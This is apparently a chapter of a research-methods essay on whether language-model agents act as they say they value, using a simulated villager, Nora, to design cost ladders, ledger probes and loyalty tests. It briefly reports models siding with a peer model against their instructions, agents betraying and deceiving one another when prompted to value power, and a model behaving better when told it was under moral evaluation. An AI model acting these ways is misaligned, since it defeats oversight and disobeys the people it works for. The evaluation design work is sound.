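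Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially acceptable answers, while revealed preferences depend on the constraints and trade-offs of the situation. Models learn from text by people whose words and choices often differ, so they may well show the same gap.

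### Pairing each question with an action

Comparing an agent's answer with its action makes sense only if both concern the same thing. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. The theory ties each question to a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, "If the council asks me this spring to settle Tomas's debt, I intend to cancel it" specifies all four, while "I value mercy" specifies none.

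| Conflict | Question for one copy of Nora | Action for another copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness or mercy | Should Tomas repay the grain, or should the village forgive the debt? | Mark the debt in the ledger as due or cancelled |
| Honesty or kindness | Should the school tell a family that their son came last? | Write the school's letter to the family |
| Rules or need | Should the keeper lend a stranger a common tool after hours? | Unlock the store or leave it locked |

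As with the earlier probes, a fresh copy of the agent needs to take the action, because an agent that has already stated its views might act mercifully only to match them. None of the actions costs Nora money, so a harsh entry can't be a way to save it.

The action also has to depend on the value. In an example from Geng and colleagues, an agent at a border checkpoint chose to deny entry to a French business traveller who had no documents. A second model classed this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an agent that favours open borders might also deny entry if it thinks its job is to enforce the checkpoint's rules. The experimenter can test in advance whether an action depends on a value by telling some copies to put mercy first and others fairness. If even these copies make the same ledger entries, the action is useless for comparing the Noras.

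It also helps to choose cases where people disagree about the right response. When nearly everyone agrees, a model that departs from its self-description may be doing what the situation requires, as a talkative person keeps quiet at a funeral. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned self-report statements into practical scenarios and tested 25 models on both. Overall, the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly, and often did not even predict which models would show more of a trait than others.

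### Personality scores and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. The study varied the model and the persona, but gave no agent a history. It tested 12 models, all now old, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model filled in questionnaires about self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

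The models then did five tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In a sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma alone, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The other three tasks measured whether it associated social groups with good or bad words, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed an answer.

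About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Assigning a persona changed the models' questionnaire answers far more than their behaviour. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to test how well scores predicted whether a run used an agreeable persona or the default one. For self-rated agreeableness, the coefficient β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 52 (e³·⁹⁵). For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to a statistically significant 0.32 depending on how the researchers wrote the persona, so the effect on behaviour was weak and inconsistent but perhaps not zero.

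The largest models did somewhat better. Across all traits and tasks, the direction matched the human one in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly better than chance.

These tasks were a hard test of whether self-reports predict behaviour. Big Five traits are so broad that their correlation with a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 even in people. An agreeable model might also be warm towards a user without changing its answer to a moral dilemma. And because the runs of each model differed only in system prompt, temperature and random seed, much of the variation in its questionnaire scores was probably resampling noise, which cannot predict noise in a card game. Two Noras with very different pasts should have more real differences for self-reports to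 predict.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether narrower questions predict behaviour better. They asked 11 models to respond to statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", then had them play the card game in the same conversation. Across the card game and the sycophancy and honesty tests, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as strongly as in people. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. On the test of social bias, the correlation was −0.59, so a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses on the test. The overall correlation also varied widely between models, at 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

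Some of this agreement between self-reports and behaviour depended on the model being able to see its earlier answers. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the agreement disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and social bias. Sycophantic behaviour was itself inconsistent from one conversation to the next. Personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

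Unstable behaviour limits any correlation, as a standard formula from psychology shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of actions)

Reliability is the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences rather than noise. If Nora's answers have a reliability of 0.81 and her ledger entries have a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect link between them would appear as a correlation of 0.45. Averaging over many fresh copies of each Nora raises both reliabilities. The experimenter also needs many histories, perhaps 20. Two Noras would always give a perfect correlation, because any two points lie on a line.

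Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do and gave it to 25 models. It failed to predict their behaviour, as questionnaires written for people had, so those questionnaires' poor fit with language models may not fully explain their failure.

An experiment on four small open models suggests one reason why stated differences may not carry over into action. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) shifted each model's internal activity in various directions while it filled in a questionnaire or played a risk-taking game. Directions derived from descriptions of personality changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed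 behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. Only 7% of that effect on behaviour carried over to a different game. By combining the two kinds, the researchers could often make a model describe itself as bolder while it played more cautiously.

Nora's memory contains descriptions of who she has become and records of what she has done. If stored text works like these internal directions, which nobody has shown, the descriptions would mainly change her answers and the records her actions. An experimenter could test this by giving one copy of Nora only the descriptions and another only the records, then comparing what they say and do.

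### Forecasts and stated values

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' predictions of their own behavior with how they played the trust game. In this game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers tested different personas on three models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, which are also old.

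The researchers asked each model how characteristics such as age and openness affect the amount a person sends, then had it play 50 personas. The median rank correlation between prediction and play ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording. When the researchers gave the models slightly altered beliefs to follow, the models' play matched those beliefs poorly, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.30.

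In a longer version, one persona played up to six rounds against a partner who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5. The models' forecasts of their own transfers were generally less accurate for rounds further ahead. Six rounds with a stingy partner amount to a short history, so asking Nora before the fork how a betrayal would change her cannot replace simulating the betrayal.

Two studies of models without simulated histories found similar gaps between stated values and behavior. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared what six models said they valued with their responses to 14,784 actions linked to particular values. The gaps were substantial and varied by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found a gap that persisted when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking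 and rewriting the finished dialogue narrowed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Asking Nora to reflect on mercy before she opens the ledger may therefore not make her entry match her answer.

### What arguments and books change

Geng and colleagues come closest to testing an accumulated history, because they changed only the text that a model had processed. They ran the same tests of a model's answers and actions before and after giving it a task. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade another using a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, models summarised political works of up to 80,000 words, from Marx's *Capital* to *The Conservative Mind*. In the research task, they searched the web for material about those works.

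The debate and persuasion tests used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, while the reading and research tests used political questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
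| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in belief often show up in behaviour, though not always to the same extent. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its statements and 40.6% of its behaviours, while Claude changed more of its behaviours than its statements. Even similar totals could come from changes on different dilemmas. If GPT-5's statements and behaviours had changed independently, both would have changed on about 22% of the dilemmas (0.547 × 0.406). An experimenter comparing the Noras should report how often statements and behaviours change together on the same case.

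Some of the behaviour tests also measured something close to a stated view. In the researchers' example of a moral dilemma, the model first chooses a view on whether a city should allow an unlicensed street performance. In the behaviour test, it plays a city official and writes the policy it would adopt, and GPT-5-mini judges which side the policy favours. The border checkpoint tests action better because the agent had to use a tool that recorded its decision.

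A further problem is that some answers would have changed anyway. If a model gives one of two answers with probability *p* each time, the chance that two attempts differ is:

2p(1 − p)

If a model gives its preferred answer with probability *p* = 0.9, 18% of its answers will change when it is asked again, even with no debate or book in between. Geng and colleagues did not subtract this resampling noise, and their significance test compares the share of changed beliefs with zero, which noise alone would exceed. Gemini's results suggest that the noise could be large, because 23% to 33% of its behaviours changed after each of the 14 works, whatever the work's politics. A model that chose its preferred action 85% of the time would change about 26% of its actions without being influenced.

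By the formula, noise alone would produce changes at most 50% of the time, so it cannot fully explain why persuasion changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs. Noise might explain the changes in GPT-5's behaviour, because those rates, 40.6% and 43.3%, are below 50% and hardly varied with the persuasion technique. But its behaviour changed more as the conversation grew longer, which suggests some real influence.

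Grok provides the clearest evidence that reading can change actions. After each of four conservative works, 59% to 70% of its behaviours changed, compared with 10% to 23% after each of the seven progressive ones. Comparing books removes much of the noise they share, just as comparing forks does. Part of the gap arose because the models began closer to the progressive side and had more room to move the other way. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because Grok's results for individual works average 32.5%, while the published total is 23.3%.

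A debate gives the model a conclusion and reasons for it, whereas Nora, who lived through Ben's fraud, has to work out for herself what it implies about debtors and may conclude only that Ben is a cheat. Reading is slightly closer to experience than a debate is, because nobody is addressing the model, but a political book still argues for political views. The prompt also asked for a summary that captured the spirit of the work, so the model had just restated the author's outlook in its own words.

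One result does suggest that context can influence a model indirectly. For each of ten political topics, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the most relevant sentences in three conservative works. Grok still changed 83% to 90% of its stated beliefs, compared with 90% after reading the full text. A work's general outlook apparently mattered more than its most relevant sentences. Repeated betrayals in a simulated history might also convey an outlook, but less clearly than a book written to defend one.

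### When value prompts do change conduct

Other experiments found that telling a model what to value changes its choices in a sensible way. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven open models short descriptions of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour in the models and in people, then correlated the two patterns. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.78 for a charity game and 0.39 for a scale of prosocial behaviour.

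This is weaker evidence about action than it appears, because most of the behaviours were measured by questionnaire. On the prosocial scale, for instance, respondents report how often they help and share. The charity game did require a choice. A player could keep 15 shekels or give them up, in which case an anonymous partner and a charity each received 15. But the models had no real money at stake, and the human results came from only 46 students. The correlation also depends on the pattern of the values' effects, not their size. If every value's effect on giving were ten times as large in people as in a model, the correlation would still be perfect.

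Yehudai and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt that is more like a history. They left out the description of the value and gave the model only a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had filled in. The average correlation with human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B's correlation rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Evidently, only some models can infer a value from examples and apply it elsewhere without having it stated.

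*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to raise or lower one value at a time in agents whose actions had consequences within a simulation. Its community of 25 GPT-4o agents, which had no personas, earned resources in three factories. Each agent needed about one unit a day and disappeared without it. Scarcity was unavoidable because 25 workers spread evenly over the factories would have produced only about 17 units a day. Agents could work, explore, send gifts or attack.

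When the prompts lowered the value agents placed on benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Across runs, raising the value placed on power correlated with betrayal at 0.87, and lowering it correlated at −0.87. Less intuitively, raising the value placed on tradition went with more cooperation, and raising the value placed on benevolence went with more sycophancy.

This is good evidence that a stated value can change what a group of agents does, but weaker evidence about individual agents. In the main runs every agent received the same prompt, so an agent might have attacked because its neighbours did. The agents' histories also diverged once the attacks began. GPT-5 identified betrayal and deception from the logs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may share biases with the agents whose behaviour it classified.

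### Why the results differ

Model size explains only part of the disagreement. Qwen3 235B's self-reports matched its behaviour best in *The Personality Illusion*, and it had the highest average score for value-related behaviour in *Teaching Values to Machines*. But GPT-4o was one of the 12 models for which an agreeable persona barely changed sycophancy overall, and it also ran the agents that turned on one another when told to value power. The same model can therefore appear consistent or inconsistent depending on the test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced, so it is a poor guide to how large the gap between self-report and behaviour is today.

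The task seems to matter more. A prompt that nearly names an action will change that action more easily than one that describes a temperament. The theory behind both sets of value prompts defines power as control over people and resources, which nearly describes attacking a neighbour for its supplies. The word "agreeable" does not specify whether to give in to a user about a moral dilemma.

The influence was also stronger in the community of agents. Each agent was told its value every day, and an early betrayal gave others a reason to retaliate. Small changes in conduct could therefore build on one another, which cannot happen when a model only fills in a questionnaire and plays one card game.

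Nora's history states no value outright, so it is closer to the filled-in questionnaire than to a value prompt. The experimenter can find out where its influence stops by testing four versions of her: one with a neutral history, one with the betrayal alone, one with the betrayal and her reflections on it, and one told outright to put fairness first. Suppose the betrayal makes her say that debtors should repay, but her ledger entries stay as merciful as those of the neutral version. If the explicit instruction does change the entries, then a preference for fairness can show up in them, and the betrayal has affected only what she says.

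## Testing loyalty conflicts and costly decisions

Nora lost nothing by cancelling Tomas's debt in the ledger, so a merciful entry doesn't show how much she would give up for mercy. Two Noras who make the same entry might still choose differently if it required a sacrifice. In a costly choice, an option makes the agent lose something it has been working to keep.

### What Nora can lose

| Stake | Nora's choice | What the experimenter has to settle first |
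|---|---|---|
| Resources she needs | Spend her savings on medicine for a stranger | Both forks have the same savings and face the same prices |
| Something irreversible | Sell her workshop to rehouse a family after a fire | Nothing that happens later in the village can bring it back |
| Harm to someone she knows | Report Ben for a theft | Both forks know the same facts about the theft |
| The end of her own run | Give away the water she needs to survive | She knows that death is final and can work out that she will die |

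Nora may part easily with credits she receives just before the probe, since they are a windfall. She should instead spend the ten days before the fork saving for a lathe, so that her memory contains the work behind the money and a plan for it. The stakes should also vary one at a time. If a single choice risks her savings, her friendship with Ben and her life, a refusal won't show which of them mattered.

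### Making the choice part of the working day

MoralSim, a set of simulated business games from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), is a useful template. An agent called John receives a description of his business, his memories of the last three rounds and a task, but no explicit goal. In one game, John's company sells a household cleaner. Each month he gets a notice of how much his company must pay to make the product environmentally safe, and he decides what to contribute. The software records the result in his memory before the next month begins.

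Another version listed two options, a safe formulation and a cheaper, harmful one. All nine models acted morally less often when choosing between two listed options than when naming a sum. This is partly because a sum allows partial contributions, but Backmann and colleagues also suspect that listing the harmful option may make it look legitimate.

Nora's choice could therefore come as a message from the village healer, between a timber order and a customer's complaint. A traveller with a fever will die without a medicine that costs 40 credits, and he can't afford it. Nora can pay with the command she uses to buy timber, or she can decline. The healer asks for an answer by noon so that the experimenter can tell a refusal from an overlooked message. Nora should also receive ordinary requests for money on earlier days, or this one will stand out as a test.

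The exact wording may not matter much. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the share of moral actions changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. But they tried this in only two of their 32 set-ups, so the healer's message still needs several versions.

### The cost ladder

Suppose each Nora has 100 credits and the medicine costs 10, 20, 40 or 80. The experimenter loads 20 fresh copies of each Nora at each price. The results might look like this:

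| Price of the medicine | Helped Nora pays | Cheated Nora pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 credits | 100% | 95% |
| 20 credits | 95% | 70% |
| 40 credits | 60% | 25% |
| 80 credits | 10% | 0% |

The stopping price is the price at which a Nora pays half the time. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring rows puts it at about 48 credits for the helped Nora and 29 for the cheated one. In the notation used earlier, Nora pays when the weight she gives the traveller's life exceeds the weight of a credit times the price, so:

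stopping price = w(traveller) / w(credit)

The ladder thus measures how much Nora cares about the traveller relative to how much she values credits. The cheated Nora may care about 40% less for the traveller, or she may care equally and value each credit about 1.7 times as much. A second ladder can separate these explanations by offering each Nora something for herself, such as a repair to her leaking roof. If both stop at 30 credits for the roof, they value money equally, and the cheated Nora cares less about the traveller. If the cheated Nora stops at 18, she has become thriftier in general, perhaps because she expects someone to defraud her again.

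As with the illness of Tomas's child, both Noras must believe that the traveller's fever is real, and that the healer will spend the money on the medicine. The top step of the ladder also needs care, because paying 80 credits leaves Nora with only 20. If food until the next payday costs 25, that step threatens her life as well as her savings.

Raising the cost of a choice step by step may not reveal a point at which a model stops making it. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models and people watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer held 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment cost more. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high for worse splits. Cost contributed 11% to 28%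 of a statistical prediction of the models' choices, compared with 31% for people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

These were old models, and the reasoning models among them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the others. But if both Noras pay at every price, the ladder has measured only a shared rule to save a dying traveller. The experimenter can then lower the benefit instead of raising the price, replacing the fever with a broken wrist or a missed coach, until some copies refuse.

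The same experiment found that asking a model to rate its emotions made it punish more. If the village software asks Nora how she feels before each decision, both forks could act more on their feelings and less on the price.

### Keeping a norm when it costs something

Backmann and colleagues varied the game, the moral context, the opponent's behavior, the threat of bankruptcy and the model, but not the agent's persona, and they did not give the agent a long history. The moral contexts were a contract to report earnings truthfully to a partner, the protection of users' privacy, and the environmentally safe cleaner. A neutral version had the same payoffs without the moral context.

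In the cleaner game, a company can lose customers by using the safe formulation. If 88 customers want to buy and both companies use it, each gets 44. If only John's competitor Kate uses the harmful one, she gets 66 and he gets 22. If both use the harmful one, the resulting scandal shrinks the market to 60 and each gets 30. In half of the set-ups, a company goes bankrupt if it falls below 20 customers in any month. In those set-ups, a company that uses the safe formulation while its competitor cheats goes bankrupt in any month with fewer than 80 customers, because it gets only a quarter of them.

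The table gives results for five of the nine models, all since replaced by newer ones. The last two columns cover only rounds in which John could have gone bankrupt.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Moral actions, moral contexts | Avoided bankruptcy, neutral version | Avoided bankruptcy, moral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 100% | 53.9% |
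| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 100% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 7.9% | 100% | 100% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts, but none did so consistently. They all acted morally less often when bankruptcy was possible, though the size of this effect varied. The threat of bankruptcy predicted Claude's behaviour moderately well but GPT-4o's hardly at all.

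GPT-4o may have gone bankrupt because it put the norm before its company's survival, or because it didn't work out that honesty would ruin the company. It avoided bankruptcy every time in the neutral version, but it also cooperated much less there, so it was taking less risk. The same doubt would arise if Nora gave away her last water. Before counting that as a sacrifice, the experimenter should ask another copy of the model how long she would live without it.

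Kate's conduct is the closest thing in MoralSim to a history. In each simulation she either always cooperated or always cheated, and John's memory of the last three rounds included her actions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, her conduct predicted John's behaviour better than any other factor. A John whom Kate cheated might be retaliating, expecting her to cheat again, or less committed to the norm. To test this, an experimenter could replace Kate after several months with a new competitor who has already switched irreversibly to the safe formulation. If the John whom Kate cheated still poisons more rivers than the John with whom she cooperated, his experience has affected more than his dealings with her.

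### Giving up health for kin

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which agents' decisions could reduce their own health. Each agent had health points that fell over time and from injuries, and it died at zero. Agents gained points by gathering plants, hunting or robbing others, and could give points away. The main model was GPT-5-mini.

The researchers used prompts to give each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who cared about others in return, and universal agents about everyone. In a separate test of parents and children, selfish parents hoarded their health points, while kin-focused parents put their children first and, in extreme cases, gave up nearly everything they had. In one full simulation, a kin-focused agent repeatedly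 gave health to its children until it could no longer recover.

These sacrifices resulted from instructions. Zhou and colleagues say that individual behaviour followed the assigned types, and they set out to study which types survived. A reflection step also checked whether each agent's plan was faithful to its type before the agent acted. Every agent also had the goal of surviving and reproducing, so a parent that died for its children was still pursuing part of that goal.

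The simulation shows that a model can play a character who gives up nearly all its health, so the prospect of death does not automatically make every character selfish. A Nora instructed to put strangers first can therefore serve as a check on the top of the cost ladder, as the instructed copies did for the ledger.

Memory also helped these agents act in character. GPT-5 correctly inferred the agents' types from their behaviour 89% of the time with the full software and 78% of the time without the memory component. The drop was modest, probably because the prompt still included each agent's type, whereas it would not include a value that exists only in Nora's memories.

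### The loyalty design

In a loyalty conflict, the right choice may harm a friend. MoralSim suggests that relationships may matter, since most models were most honest in the contract game, where Kate was John's partner, and least moral in the privacy game, where she was his competitor. But the two games also differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would keep the wrongdoing the same and change only who did it.

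Suppose Nora sees someone steal from the common store. The thief is a stranger, a rival carpenter, or her friend Ben, and takes either a saw or the only fever medicine during an outbreak, which makes six cases. Nora and Ben were friends before the fork. In the helped fork, he then stays up for two nights to finish her order, while in the neutral fork they just remain friends. The invented figures below show the share of copies that report the thief, with two possible results for the helped Nora.

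| Thief and theft | Neutral Nora | Helped Nora, result A | Helped Nora, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, saw | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| Ben, medicine | 85% | 50% | 55% |
| Rival, saw | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Rival, medicine | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Stranger, saw | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Stranger, medicine | 95% | 95% | 65% |

In result A, Ben's help changed only how Nora treats Ben, which shows attachment. In result B, she is more lenient towards everyone, including people who never helped her, which points to a change in her values. If she were more lenient about saws but not medicine, that would mean she had raised the level of harm at which she reports people.

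Result A needs one more check, because Nora may have come to value loyalty itself. Ben is the only friend in the table, so gratitude to him and a stronger principle of standing by friends would produce the same result. The experimenter can add Clara, a friend from the first ten days who was away for the next two weeks. If the helped Nora also protects Clara more than the neutral Nora does, gratitude to Ben can't be the whole reason. The experimenter could also ask Nora whether a stranger should report his oldest friend, which would test the same principle without involving anyone she knows.

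Self-interest can also look like loyalty. If the village expels thieves, Nora loses a useful helper by reporting Ben. The experimenter can remove this motive by having Ben leave the village for good the next morning, whatever she does. Reports should be anonymous so that fear of the rival's revenge doesn't affect her choice. Every thief should also give the same reason for stealing, so that Nora can't assume Ben had a better one.

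The cost ladder also works here. The warden could fine silent witnesses 10, 20, 40 or 80 credits, and the fine at which Nora gives Ben up measures how much she values protecting him.

The closest experiment is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which tested six models on every combination of four degrees of crime and four relationships, from stranger to family member. The models reported the culprit more often as the crime became more serious and less often as the relationship became closer. However, the relationship was only a phrase such as "their best friend" in a short prompt. The models had no shared past with the culprit and lost nothing by reporting.

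In that experiment, each model also answered three questions about every case: whether reporting is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always judged that reporting was right, but predicted that people would protect those close to them. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people. So asking what "Nora, a carpenter" does next may produce a prediction about carpenters, while asking "What do you do?" may produce the model's own standard. A difference in loyalty between forks might appear under the first wording but not the second, so the experimenter should try both.

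*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented in 2026, found that models told only of past interactions with another model sided with it against their instructions, more often when it had been cooperative. An experimenter should therefore add a version of Nora with a neutral history and one sentence saying that Ben once helped her. If she protects him as much as the Nora whose history includes his help, living through those two nights had no more effect than being told about them.

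### Do simulated stakes count?

The obvious objection is that the model has nothing at stake. Nora's credits are numbers in a file, nobody really has a fever, and the experimenter deletes each copy after the probe regardless of its decision. A model that recognises the village as fiction can therefore be generous without giving anything up.

But simulated losses change what models do, whether or not the models have anything at stake. All nine models in MoralSim acted morally less often when John could go bankrupt, even though he and his company were fictional either way. An agent managing a real budget also encounters its money as text in its input, so a tendency to protect a balance or give it away could affect real money.

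This reply has limits because a model may distinguish a simulated village from a real bank account. The tractor driver described earlier spared the pig only when its briefing mentioned moral evaluation. Simulated choices are therefore better evidence of differences between forks than of what either fork would do with real money. Both Noras face the same fictional scenario, so the fact that it is fictional can't by itself explain why one pays more. It could still hide a difference between them by leading both to pay everything.

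The experimenter can check whether 40 credits matters to Nora by looking at how she spends credits elsewhere. It does if she haggles over timber and puts off buying the lathe until she can afford it, but not if she spends the same amount on a hat.

### What people say and what they do

Psychologists face a similar problem, since most research on moral dilemmas asks people to imagine them. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged one in a laboratory. Students saw two cages wired to a shock machine and were told that five mice would receive a painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the 83 who only read about the situation said they would.

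All the students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas. Among those asked only whether they would press the button, students who favoured harming one to save many were more likely to say yes (odds ratio 2.14). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant, but their earlier judgments did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

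Critics showed that although one association was significant and the other was not, the difference between them was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, and said that the experiment had too few participants to determine whether the associations differed. An experimenter could make the same mistake with the Noras by concluding that the forks differ because price has a significant effect in one and not in the other.

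In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that the result of the mouse experiment might not apply to other kinds of harm. In their earlier experiment, participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. When the meals were real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants did so, compared with 91% and 73% who said they would. Participants were therefore less willing to intervene when the harm was real, the opposite of what happened in the mouse experiment.

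They also doubted that the students believed in the shocks. Few students were certain that no shock would come, but the average answer was 55 on a scale from 0 (sure of a shock) to 100 (sure of none). Bostyn and colleagues found the same results after excluding the firmest sceptics. Even so, many students made their "real" choices while unsure whether a shock would come. An agent that may suspect its village is a simulation would, at best, choose under similar doubt.

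An experiment with money comes closest to the cost ladder. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people £20 and let them spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or stop electric shocks to another person. People who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined the task said they would keep £1.53. The groups were small, with 20 and 26 people, and part of the gap may have arisen because the imagined version asked for one overall decision instead of 20 small ones. In a second study, adding context to the imagined version brought people's answers closer to real behaviour. This result gives some support for placing Nora's choice inside her working day instead of describing it to her in a paragraph.

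In more recent work, imagined choices did predict real ones to some extent. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) invited back 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier, and had them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. The earlier answers predicted some of the new choices, such as consistently minimising the number of bonuses lost. Personality traits mostly did not, much as personality scores were poor predictors of models' behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*. A dollar is a small stake, though, so these results are weak evidence of how people make painful decisions.

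*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* raised the stakes by using human victims and real shocks. Its 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a painful shock or a third person would receive it instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay about the research, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

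After watching the first shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. The number of people at risk was the same, but participants now knew who had already suffered, and that changed what seemed fair. Nothing suggests that their values had changed in those few minutes.

The cheated Nora could reason in the same way. She has already lost money to Ben, so she might refuse to pay for the traveller's medicine because she thinks it is someone else's turn, even if she values the traveller's life as much as the helped Nora does. Repaying her stolen savings before the probe would give both Noras the same balance, but she might still feel she had done her share. The experimenter can compare her with a Nora who lost the same timber in a storm, and ask both how much a third villager, who has lost nothing, should pay.

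## Analysing the results, with a worked example

After the frozen Noras have made their choices, the experimenter has to separate variation between histories from resampling noise. All figures about Nora in this section are invented.

The experimenter forks Nora 20 times, and each fork lives through a different fortnight in its own copy of the village. The healer then asks for 30 credits to treat the traveller with the fever. The experimenter puts this request to 30 fresh copies of each fork, which gives 600 choices. The copies help 60% of the time overall, but one fork's copies help 11 times out of 30 and another's help 26 times. The standard deviation of the 20 forks' helping rates is 0.15.

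### Separating histories from noise

The rates would vary even if all 20 forks were equally inclined to help, just as 20 fair coins tossed 30 times each would not all land heads 15 times. The variance that chance alone gives a rate is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the chance of helping and m is the number of answers. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves the part due to the histories:

observed variance = 0.15² = 0.0225

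resampling noise = 0.6 × 0.4 / 30 = 0.008

between-history variance = 0.0225 − 0.008 ≈ 0.015

The exact difference is 0.0145, which rises to 0.015 after a small correction because the forks' rates are not all 60%. The square root of this is 0.12, so the forks' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

To check whether this is a fluke, the experimenter can shuffle the 600 choices among the forks several thousand times and recalculate the standard deviation each time. The shuffled values would centre on about 0.09, exceed 0.113 only about 5% of the time, and almost never reach 0.15.

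The next step is to compare the between-history variance with the variance of all single choices, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Statisticians call the resulting share the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-history variance / total variance = 0.015 / 0.24 ≈ 6%

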